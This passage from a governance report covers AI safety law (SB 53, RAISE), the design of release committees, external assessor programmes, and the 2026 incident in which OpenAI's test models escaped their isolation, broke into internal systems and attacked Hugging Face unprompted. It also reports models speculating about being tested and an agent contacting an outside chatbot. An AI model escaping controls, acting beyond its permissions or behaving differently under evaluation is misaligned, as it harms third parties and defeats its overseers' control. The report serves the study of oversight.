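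The law may discourage companies from giving responsible AI teams clear powers. A developer whose framework promised the head of responsible AI a veto could be fined if the chief executive ignored it. Google DeepMind's promise of approval by "the appropriate governance function" would be much harder to break, because it does not specify who that is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not identify who approves a model either.

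SB 53 covers only some of the harms a responsible AI team worries about. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal got Larch to write malware and then carried out the attack personally, the harm would probably fall outside the definition. Harm from Larch's medical advice in Swahili would also fall outside it.

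Reporting requirements are narrow too. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU's Code asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one is hurt.

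### Protection for people who object

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them.

If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This makes objecting less risky for the employee, but the law protects disclosing information and does not mention refusing to approve a release.

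Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and share the concerns and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A safety researcher could therefore reach the board even against the chief executive's wishes. But if the committee meets a week before Larch's launch, a quarterly report could easily reach the directors after the model is public.

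Ethics staff who work on discrimination or medical advice may not count as covered employees, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before it passed. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

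The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

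*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the framework required those safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

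Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

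As with Challenger, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Indirect tests might not be enough for OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy, or for the Attorney General to show that the model had it. The law excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might protect OpenAI only from the charge of making a misleading statement.

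The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding or penalty had become public by early December 2026, so nobody outside the company had settled what its promise meant.

Whatever the outcome, the dispute changes the position of OpenAI's safety staff. They advised the company's leaders that the model lacked autonomy, and the company then used that judgement in its public defence. Executives need the safety staff's support to show that a release was lawful, which gives the staff more influence but could also put them under more pressure to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

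### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to revise it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

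The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The department also supervises banks, and bank regulators are used to asking whether risk staff have enough independence and standing. It could ask AI developers similar questions, but the Act itself does not give safety staff power over a release.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits will check whether developers follow their own standards. An auditor could find that a company had launched a model without an approval its framework required, but would have no grounds to object if the framework let the chief executive decide alone.

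The case for this approach is that legislators do not yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management while producing evidence for later policies. A law that required every developer to have a seven-member committee might preserve a bad design. But Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little, since a company need only choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it until the company decides to change it.

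The federal government could also challenge these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Two voluntary standards

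Companies that do not develop frontier AI models are more likely to use general standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. Under it, top management assigns responsibilities, and staff assess a system's effects on people and check that it meets the company's requirements before deployment. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard. The certificate applies to the management system, so it does not mean that any particular product is safe or that the responsible AI team could have stopped its release.

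The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and offers no certification for it. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and calls for the organisation to determine whether development or deployment should proceed. It also recommends stopping, at least temporarily, when a system presents unacceptable risks. A hospital could use the framework to plan a release gate, but would still have to decide who controls it.

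### What directors must listen to

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, gives directors a duty of oversight. The 1996 Caremark case established that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. They also must not knowingly ignore that system's warnings.

The ice cream maker Blue Bell shows how this can apply to safety. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety issues. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors to proceed. By analogy, a company whose whole business is AI models would be unwise to have a board that never hears from its safety staff.

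In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that corporate officers have a similar duty within their own areas. A head of responsible AI who is an officer may therefore have to report serious warning signs to the board or the chief executive.

Directors can meet this duty by listening to a warning, even if they then disagree with it. If Larch's directors heard about the malware, debated it and approved the launch, a court would probably treat the approval as a business decision and not intervene. Shareholders rarely win these cases, and victims of a cyberattack could not sue under the duty because directors owe it to the company.

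However, directors cannot knowingly let the company break the law for profit, and SB 53 makes breaking some safety promises illegal. A director who would have accepted the risk of a small fine has more reason to object to a release if approving it could also be a breach of duty.

### The US government steps in

In 2026 the US government gained more influence over some releases than any company's responsible AI team is known to have. An executive order Trump signed in June created a voluntary system for giving the government access to the most capable models before release. Lawfare reports that a planned signing ceremony fell through after technology leaders objected. Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised order that cut the maximum access period from 90 days to 30. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

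On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, forcing it to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already put Fable 5 through its own release process, so the government in effect overrode the company's decision to launch it.

According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the US administration, it would first offer its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

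Critics with quite different politics called this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order created a system of involuntary approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the release. It also suggests that the administration may have been continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

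Legally, the critics are wrong, because no law requires a developer to get permission before launching a model. The government also delayed or limited these releases but did not block them permanently. Still, a company that has seen a rival lose its two best models for 19 days may treat a request as an order. In the terms used for committees, the government had real authority over these launches but no formal right to approve them.

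The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework for the voluntary AI testing system in early August but did not publish it. It was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A normal licensing system would at least tell developers what standard to meet and how to appeal.

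Classified rules make the responsible AI team's job harder. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most staff at AI companies lack the security clearances to read them. At Larch's company, the head of responsible AI might have to tell the committee whether the model was ready for a government review without knowing what the reviewers would look for.

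There is still a case for letting a government stop a release, because it can weigh harms to people outside the company and may know about threats that the company does not. Transformer notes that Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Anthropic's support for this power did not settle who should use it or what evidence they should need.

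## How should a committee with power over releases be designed?

The main laws on frontier AI leave companies to decide who can stop a release, so a company that wants a committee with this power has to write most of the rules itself. Many experts agree on what the committee should check. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what AGI developers should do, and 51 replied. Of those 51, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, have third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them and do red teaming. Those who replied may have been more supportive of such measures than the 41 who did not. A company could also adopt all five measures and still let the head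 of product decide whether to launch.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out options for a board that reviews a company's decisions. They see such a board as an extra layer of defence and doubt that one design suits every company. They warn that rules that look like formalities, such as how many members must attend, can affect how much a board achieves.

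### Which releases the committee reviews

A committee could review every release, only the risky ones, or only those that product teams choose to send it. If it reviews every release, its members will soon have no time to study any of them properly. If product teams choose, the people who want to launch a product also decide whether the committee reviews it.

A better rule lists events that trigger a review regardless of how risky the product team thinks the update is. These could include a new model, a new group of users such as children or patients, a new ability to act on a user's behalf, and the removal of a safeguard. The rule should compare each update with the last version the committee reviewed, because small changes add up. If ten updates each raise a model's score on a hacking test by 4%, the score rises by 48% in total, although no single update looks important.

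Some cases will still be unclear, and the responsible AI team should decide those, not the product team.

### Members and chair

An ethics board can be inside or outside the company. As Schuett and colleagues explain, an outside board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions binding, and its members are freer to put the public's interests first. But few companies are likely to accept one, and outsiders take longer to learn how a company works. Employees get information more easily, but they have less protection if they argue for something unpopular, and management can disband their committee. A company could combine the two by giving one or two outsiders a vote on a committee of employees.

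Google's short-lived council had eight members, while Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, had 22. A release committee probably works better with closer to eight members because it has to decide quickly, though one member's conflict of interest matters more in a smaller group.

The committee should hear from the heads of sales and communications, who know how a delay would hurt the company, but they do not need a vote to explain that. The staff who tested the model should also attend, because senior people have more influence but often have not tested it themselves.

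The chair decides when the committee meets and when to end discussion. If the head of product were chair, they could schedule the meeting for the week before launch. The head of responsible AI would be both presenting evidence and running the discussion of it. The head of security or an independent director would be a safer choice than either.

A seat on the committee can also make a critic less willing to object. Someone who plans launches with the same colleagues every week may start to feel that objecting is disloyal, and will find it awkward to criticise a model they voted to release. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, makes the related argument that outside evaluators' work has ended up helping AI companies.

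This is a real danger, but a critic who stays off the committee may hear about a launch too late to affect it. The company can reduce the danger by giving a vote to the head of responsible AI but not to the people who run the tests. The testers can then report a problem with a released model without having to admit that they were wrong to approve it.

### Majority, unanimity or a veto

When most members lean towards launching, one vote rarely decides the result, so a simple majority gives the responsible AI team little formal power. Requiring unanimity gives the team a veto, but it gives every other member one too, so the head of communications could block a useful product because of one embarrassing headline.

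A narrower option is to require the team's signature only on questions it is qualified to judge. The head of responsible AI could refuse to sign because Larch writes malware, but not because the price is too high. When refusing, the head should have to name the risk, give the evidence and explain what would change the decision, so that the team can't use its signature to block releases for other reasons.

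Product teams might stop caring about safety if somebody else has to catch the problems, a possibility Schuett and colleagues raise about any board that helps to assess risks. Suppose Larch's product team finds 80% of serious flaws by itself, and the responsible AI team finds 70% of those that remain. Together they find 94%. If the product team relaxes and finds only 50%, the total falls to 85%, and the company loses much of the benefit of the second check. But the company would be worse off than with no second check only if the product team found fewer than a third of the flaws.

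The reviewers may do worse than that calculation assumes when careless colleagues send them more flaws to find. The company should therefore make the product team submit its own risk assessment first, and count any serious flaw the reviewers find against the head of product's bonus.

### What silence means

Schuett and colleagues caution that a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction. For a release committee, inaction either blocks a launch or lets it proceed, depending on whether the company requires votes to approve a launch or to stop one. Suppose three of the seven members miss the meeting about Larch, and the other four split evenly. Larch launches if four votes are needed to stop it, but not if four are needed to approve it.

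The same choice arises when the responsible AI team misses a deadline. Treating silence as approval stops an overworked or stubborn team from blocking a product by not responding, but it rewards a product team that sends its documents late or sends too many to read. Treating silence as refusal puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, which makes more sense when a mistake could be very harmful.

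A company can set a different default for each level of risk. A minor update might go ahead if nobody objects within ten days. A new model should not be released if the committee doesn't respond, but the case should then pass automatically to the chief executive so that it isn't left undecided.

### Who can override a refusal

If nobody can override the head of responsible AI, one person's mistake could keep a useful product from the public indefinitely, but if any senior executive can, the head's approval is easy to bypass. Letting only the chief executive override the head makes it clear who is responsible. The board of directors would be slower, but giving it the power instead takes the decision away from the people with sales targets.

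Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the directors override an ethics board if they reach the same majority as the board did. After the eight-to-four vote at Axon, for example, the company's directors would have needed a two-thirds majority to go ahead. Even a binding contract could not physically prevent a launch, though, and the worst legal consequence for the company would be having to pay for breaking it. Members can also publish their objections or threaten to resign, but this is much riskier for an employee than for an outsider with another job.

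An override of the committee's decision should be in writing and reach the directors while they can still stop the launch, since they may otherwise learn about the disagreement from the news.

Critics worry that such committees serve as a liability shield. After a disaster, the company can say that seven senior people reviewed the product, and each of them can blame the others. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethics principles that are mainly a public relations tool, and a committee could serve the same purpose. A written override makes this harder because it shows that a particular executive knew about the risk and accepted it. Company lawyers may therefore advise people to write less down, so the rules should make the document a condition of the release.

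### Reporting lines, money and dismissal

A responsible AI team that reports to the head of product has to criticise its own boss's plans. Reporting to the chief executive is better, but the chief executive usually wants the launch too. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board lost less in the financial crisis. However, a team that reported only to part-time directors might lose touch with daily work. As a compromise, the head of responsible AI could report to the chief executive but meet the board risk committee regularly without other executives in the room.

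A central team can also become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* explains. Moving risk specialists into the teams that build the models puts them next to the engineers who can fix the problems. A company can get most of this benefit by seating specialists with product teams while the head of responsible AI still sets their pay and judges their work. If the product manager did that instead, the specialists would probably soften their objections.

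Funding also affects a committee's independence. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta paid several years ahead through a trust. This made it harder for Meta to use the money as leverage. An internal team can't easily be that independent, but directors could approve its budget for two or three years at a time. Team members' bonuses should not depend on launches.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company should be able to remove a board member only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of a decision the member made. This could also protect bad reviewers, though the directors could still agree to dismiss someone for poor work. They should hear from that person first, since an angry executive may describe a disagreement as poor work.

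In 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, staff who handle unwelcome findings will more readily believe their jobs are safe if the directors have to approve their dismissal.

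### Access and time

Schuett and colleagues note that a company may withhold information from its reviewers, delay it or hide an important fact in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. They advise cross-checking several sources, because management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative.

An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning included speculation about being tested. A reviewer who sees only the final answers would miss this. The responsible AI team therefore needs the model's reasoning, earlier versions of the model, records of how staff have used it, and enough computing power to run its own tests.

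The team also needs time for its review, and the review period should start when the team has received everything it needs. If the period starts on a fixed date, a product team can shorten the review by handing over the last test results late.

When review delays a launch, people wait longer for a product that might help them. This harm is easy to overlook because those people seldom know what they are missing. A company can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the review, exempting minor updates and involving the reviewers early. Eight weeks of review may delay a launch by only one week if the other seven overlap with development. The committee can also approve the safe parts of a product first, if engineers can separate them from the rest.

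A release committee needs different rules for emergencies. Meta's Oversight Board had to give its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and usually two days' notice of a remote one. A release committee may need to meet the same afternoon if a model that is already public turns out to be dangerous. It should be able to call that meeting without waiting for the company to ask.

### What the company publishes, and who checks the committee

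*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies would make clear what they tested, how they tested it and how the results informed their decisions. Outsiders would learn most about a committee from the account of how results informed decisions. SE-ML also advises leaders to make it visible when they have delayed or redesigned a product on ethical grounds.

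The company can publish the number of refusals and overrides each year, with the reasons for the most important ones, and keep the minutes private. Publishing everything would be a mistake because details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, and members may speak less frankly if they expect to see their words in the news.

Someone also has to check that the committee follows its own rules. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for giving such work to internal auditors. An auditor could, for example, check whether any of twenty recent updates should have gone to the committee but didn't. Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that audits help only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that outside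 checks mostly miss the risks of models used internally before release, which internal auditors might be better placed to examine.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Directors who rely on executives for information can also get it from outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that those outsiders should work inside the company, with the same access as employees. Outside evaluators have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

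On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of each organisation's work. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

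Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for its part of the programme:

| Issue | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; their raw reasoning; selected tests and safety documents. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve them and can screen for conflicts of interest |
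| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Disputes | Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Say over releases | None listed |

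Transluce could therefore influence a release only through the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The report could give the committee a valuable check on what OpenAI's own staff tell it, but it will help with a particular launch only if it arrives in time.

Refusing payment removes only one conflict of interest. OpenAI's rules for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An unpaid assessor that hopes for a similar offer still has a reason to soften its criticism.

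Other assessors have tried different payment rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, accepts payment for some assessments but never makes the payment depend on the results. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and took nothing for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Unpaid work is hard to expand, so AVERI's Miles Brundage has raised the possibility of pooled industry funding. If whoever ran the pool also chose the assessors, no single company could punish a harsh assessor by hiring someone else next time.

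Publication rights are just as hard to design. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

An earlier assessment at Anthropic shows how much such rules can remove from a report. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose this, so readers know they are partly taking its conclusions on trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before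 publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but the company could use the time to launch before the findings are published.

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of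 one model's training".

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, as Transluce itself said when it announced its pilot. The programme still gives outsiders more access than they had before, and the assessors can tell the public what OpenAI refused to let them see. A company that wants assessors to inform its release decisions should agree on their access in advance, since otherwise it can narrow their work when the findings become inconvenient.

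### A charter for Larch's company

Suppose Larch's company has 900 employees and adopted this charter before it trained the model:

1. The committee reviews every new model, and every update that adds an ability, adds a group of users or removes a safeguard. The responsible AI team decides unclear cases.
2. The heads of engineering, legal affairs, product, responsible AI and security have one vote each. The head of security chairs. The heads of sales and communications attend without a vote.
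3. Before testing starts, the board risk committee sets limits for the most serious risks, with a margin for what the tests may miss.
4. The responsible AI team has four weeks with the model, its safeguards and all test results. The four weeks start when the last item arrives.
5. A release needs three votes and the signature of the head of responsible AI. A refusal must include the evidence and what would change the answer. Silence counts as a refusal and goes to the chief executive.
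6. The chief executive may override a refusal in writing, unless a risk exceeds a limit under rule 3. The board risk committee gets both sides' reasons and has five working days to stop the release or attach conditions.
7. The board risk committee sets the head of responsible AI's pay and the team's budget, and must approve the head's dismissal.
8. The company publishes the number of reviews, refusals and overrides each year, and how long the reviews took.

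The product team hands over the model 42 days before Larch is due to launch. The malware filter arrives on day 10, so the review runs until day 38. The committee then votes four to one to launch, but the head of responsible AI refuses to sign, for two reasons.

One is the malware, for which the board risk committee has set a limit of 3%. The committee doubles the measured success rate as a safety margin, so Larch's 2% counts as 4% and is over the limit. The doubling is arbitrary, as the head of product says, but the directors chose it before anyone knew Larch's score. The chief executive can't override the refusal, so engineers tighten the filter. On day 48, new tests show a success rate of 1%, which counts as 2% and is within the limit. The tighter filter also blocks some legitimate questions from security researchers.

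The other reason is the medical advice in Swahili, for which the directors set no limit. The head of responsible AI wants Larch to decline all medical questions in that language. The head of product replies that most answers are good and that some users have no doctor nearby. On day 40 the chief executive sides with the head of product, signs an override, and proposes a warning message instead of refusals.

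The board risk committee asks how often the answers were dangerous. In 400 test questions, Larch gave 12 dangerous answers in Swahili and one in English, and 11 of the 12 were about drug doses or emergencies. The directors decide that Larch must decline those two kinds of question in Swahili and may answer the rest with a warning.

Larch launches on day 49, a week late. If the committee had decided by majority vote alone, Larch would have launched on time with the weaker filter and no restriction on its medical advice. If the head of responsible AI had held an absolute veto, Swahili speakers would have lost the good answers along with the dangerous ones. But if the ethics staff had tested Larch only in English, the charter would have made no difference to the medical advice.

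## What harms can a release decision not prevent?

The charter gave Larch's committee control over only the launch. By then the company had trained Larch, let testers write malware with it and perhaps given it to its own engineers. After the launch, the company will update Larch, and customers will connect it to tools the committee never saw. If the committee blocks the launch, a rival may sell a similar model anyway.

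### The attack on Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company ran the models with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to target it. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part over a weekend, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

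According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Even a perfectly designed veto over releases could not have prevented this activity, because there was no planned release to block.

Staff had seen signs of trouble for months. The earliest warning in this timeline comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and most of the rest from Not For Private Gain.

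| When | What staff noticed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees emailed top executives about weak security | Executives replied that tests had to move quickly to keep release dates |
| May | Agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages | The team did not understand what this meant |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber tests | They advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
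| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | OpenAI began a security response and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | The service was working again | OpenAI resumed the cyber tests |
| By 21 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police | OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, and said so publicly |

The team's mistake in May is easier to excuse than the restart in July, because by then the company knew that its agents had brought down one of its own systems. Not For Private Gain attributes the advice of 27 June to OpenAI's responders but does not identify who approved the restart. The executives' reply to the two employees suggests that a launch date can make testing more dangerous long before any release committee meets.

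OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had misclassified these tests.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier failures. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the failures fell within it. If nobody told the directors, the company needs a rule about what staff must report to them. If the directors knew and let the tests continue, better reporting would not have helped. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, which is the first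 clear sign of the committee's involvement.

Other companies had similar problems. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The hack happened during a test that an independent company had set up wrongly. Outside testers can give a release committee better evidence, but they also add another place from which a model can escape.

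### Who can stop training at OpenAI

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August.

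Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also worried about Astra, the model whose launch it had slowed that month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

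That rule applies much earlier than a release gate, but only once somebody decides that a model is at the Critical level. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this.

In August OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping work in progress. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before this rule, in June, responders had let the tests run because they saw no need to stop them. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

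A smaller incident soon tested the new arrangements when, on 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reports. That was a large improvement on the summer, but still five times the 30-minute limit, if the limit covered this alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

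OpenAI has since described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control will not help much if staff spend two hours deciding whether to give the order.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

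The procedure gives safety staff an unusual amount of power, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

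On paper, OpenAI's head of safety therefore has more power over training than over releases, where safety staff make a recommendation that leadership can reject. The guidelines also require the company to give bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee access to the safety case. But OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines in September, and the source does not mention any rule on whether Sam Altman could override a veto.

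These procedures also depend on employees who are willing to write a harsh dissent or pause an expensive run. Two of the three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the third had co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and other oversight bodies, that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter is one side of a dispute, but those colleagues are the people best placed to know whether the new rules work.

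### A gate before employees use the model

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, distinguishes it from research, where models stay in isolated environments, and from external deployment, where the public can use them. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

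Internal deployment is a big step because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would act. The model must pass these tests before employees can use it. During internal use, OpenAI monitors all of the model's activity and reviews the resulting alerts before deciding on a public release.

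It is less clear who decides that a model has passed. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, but 日本時事新聞's detailed account does not identify who makes the final decision on internal use.

| Decision | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Pausing a run at OpenAI after a serious alert | The safety, security and research teams |
| Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run at OpenAI | Senior research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
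| Letting OpenAI's employees use a model in ordinary work | Not stated; the Safety Advisory Group may review the decision |
| Releasing an OpenAI model to the public | The company's leadership, though the Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt the release |
| Developing or deploying a model at Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

### Anthropic delays its next model

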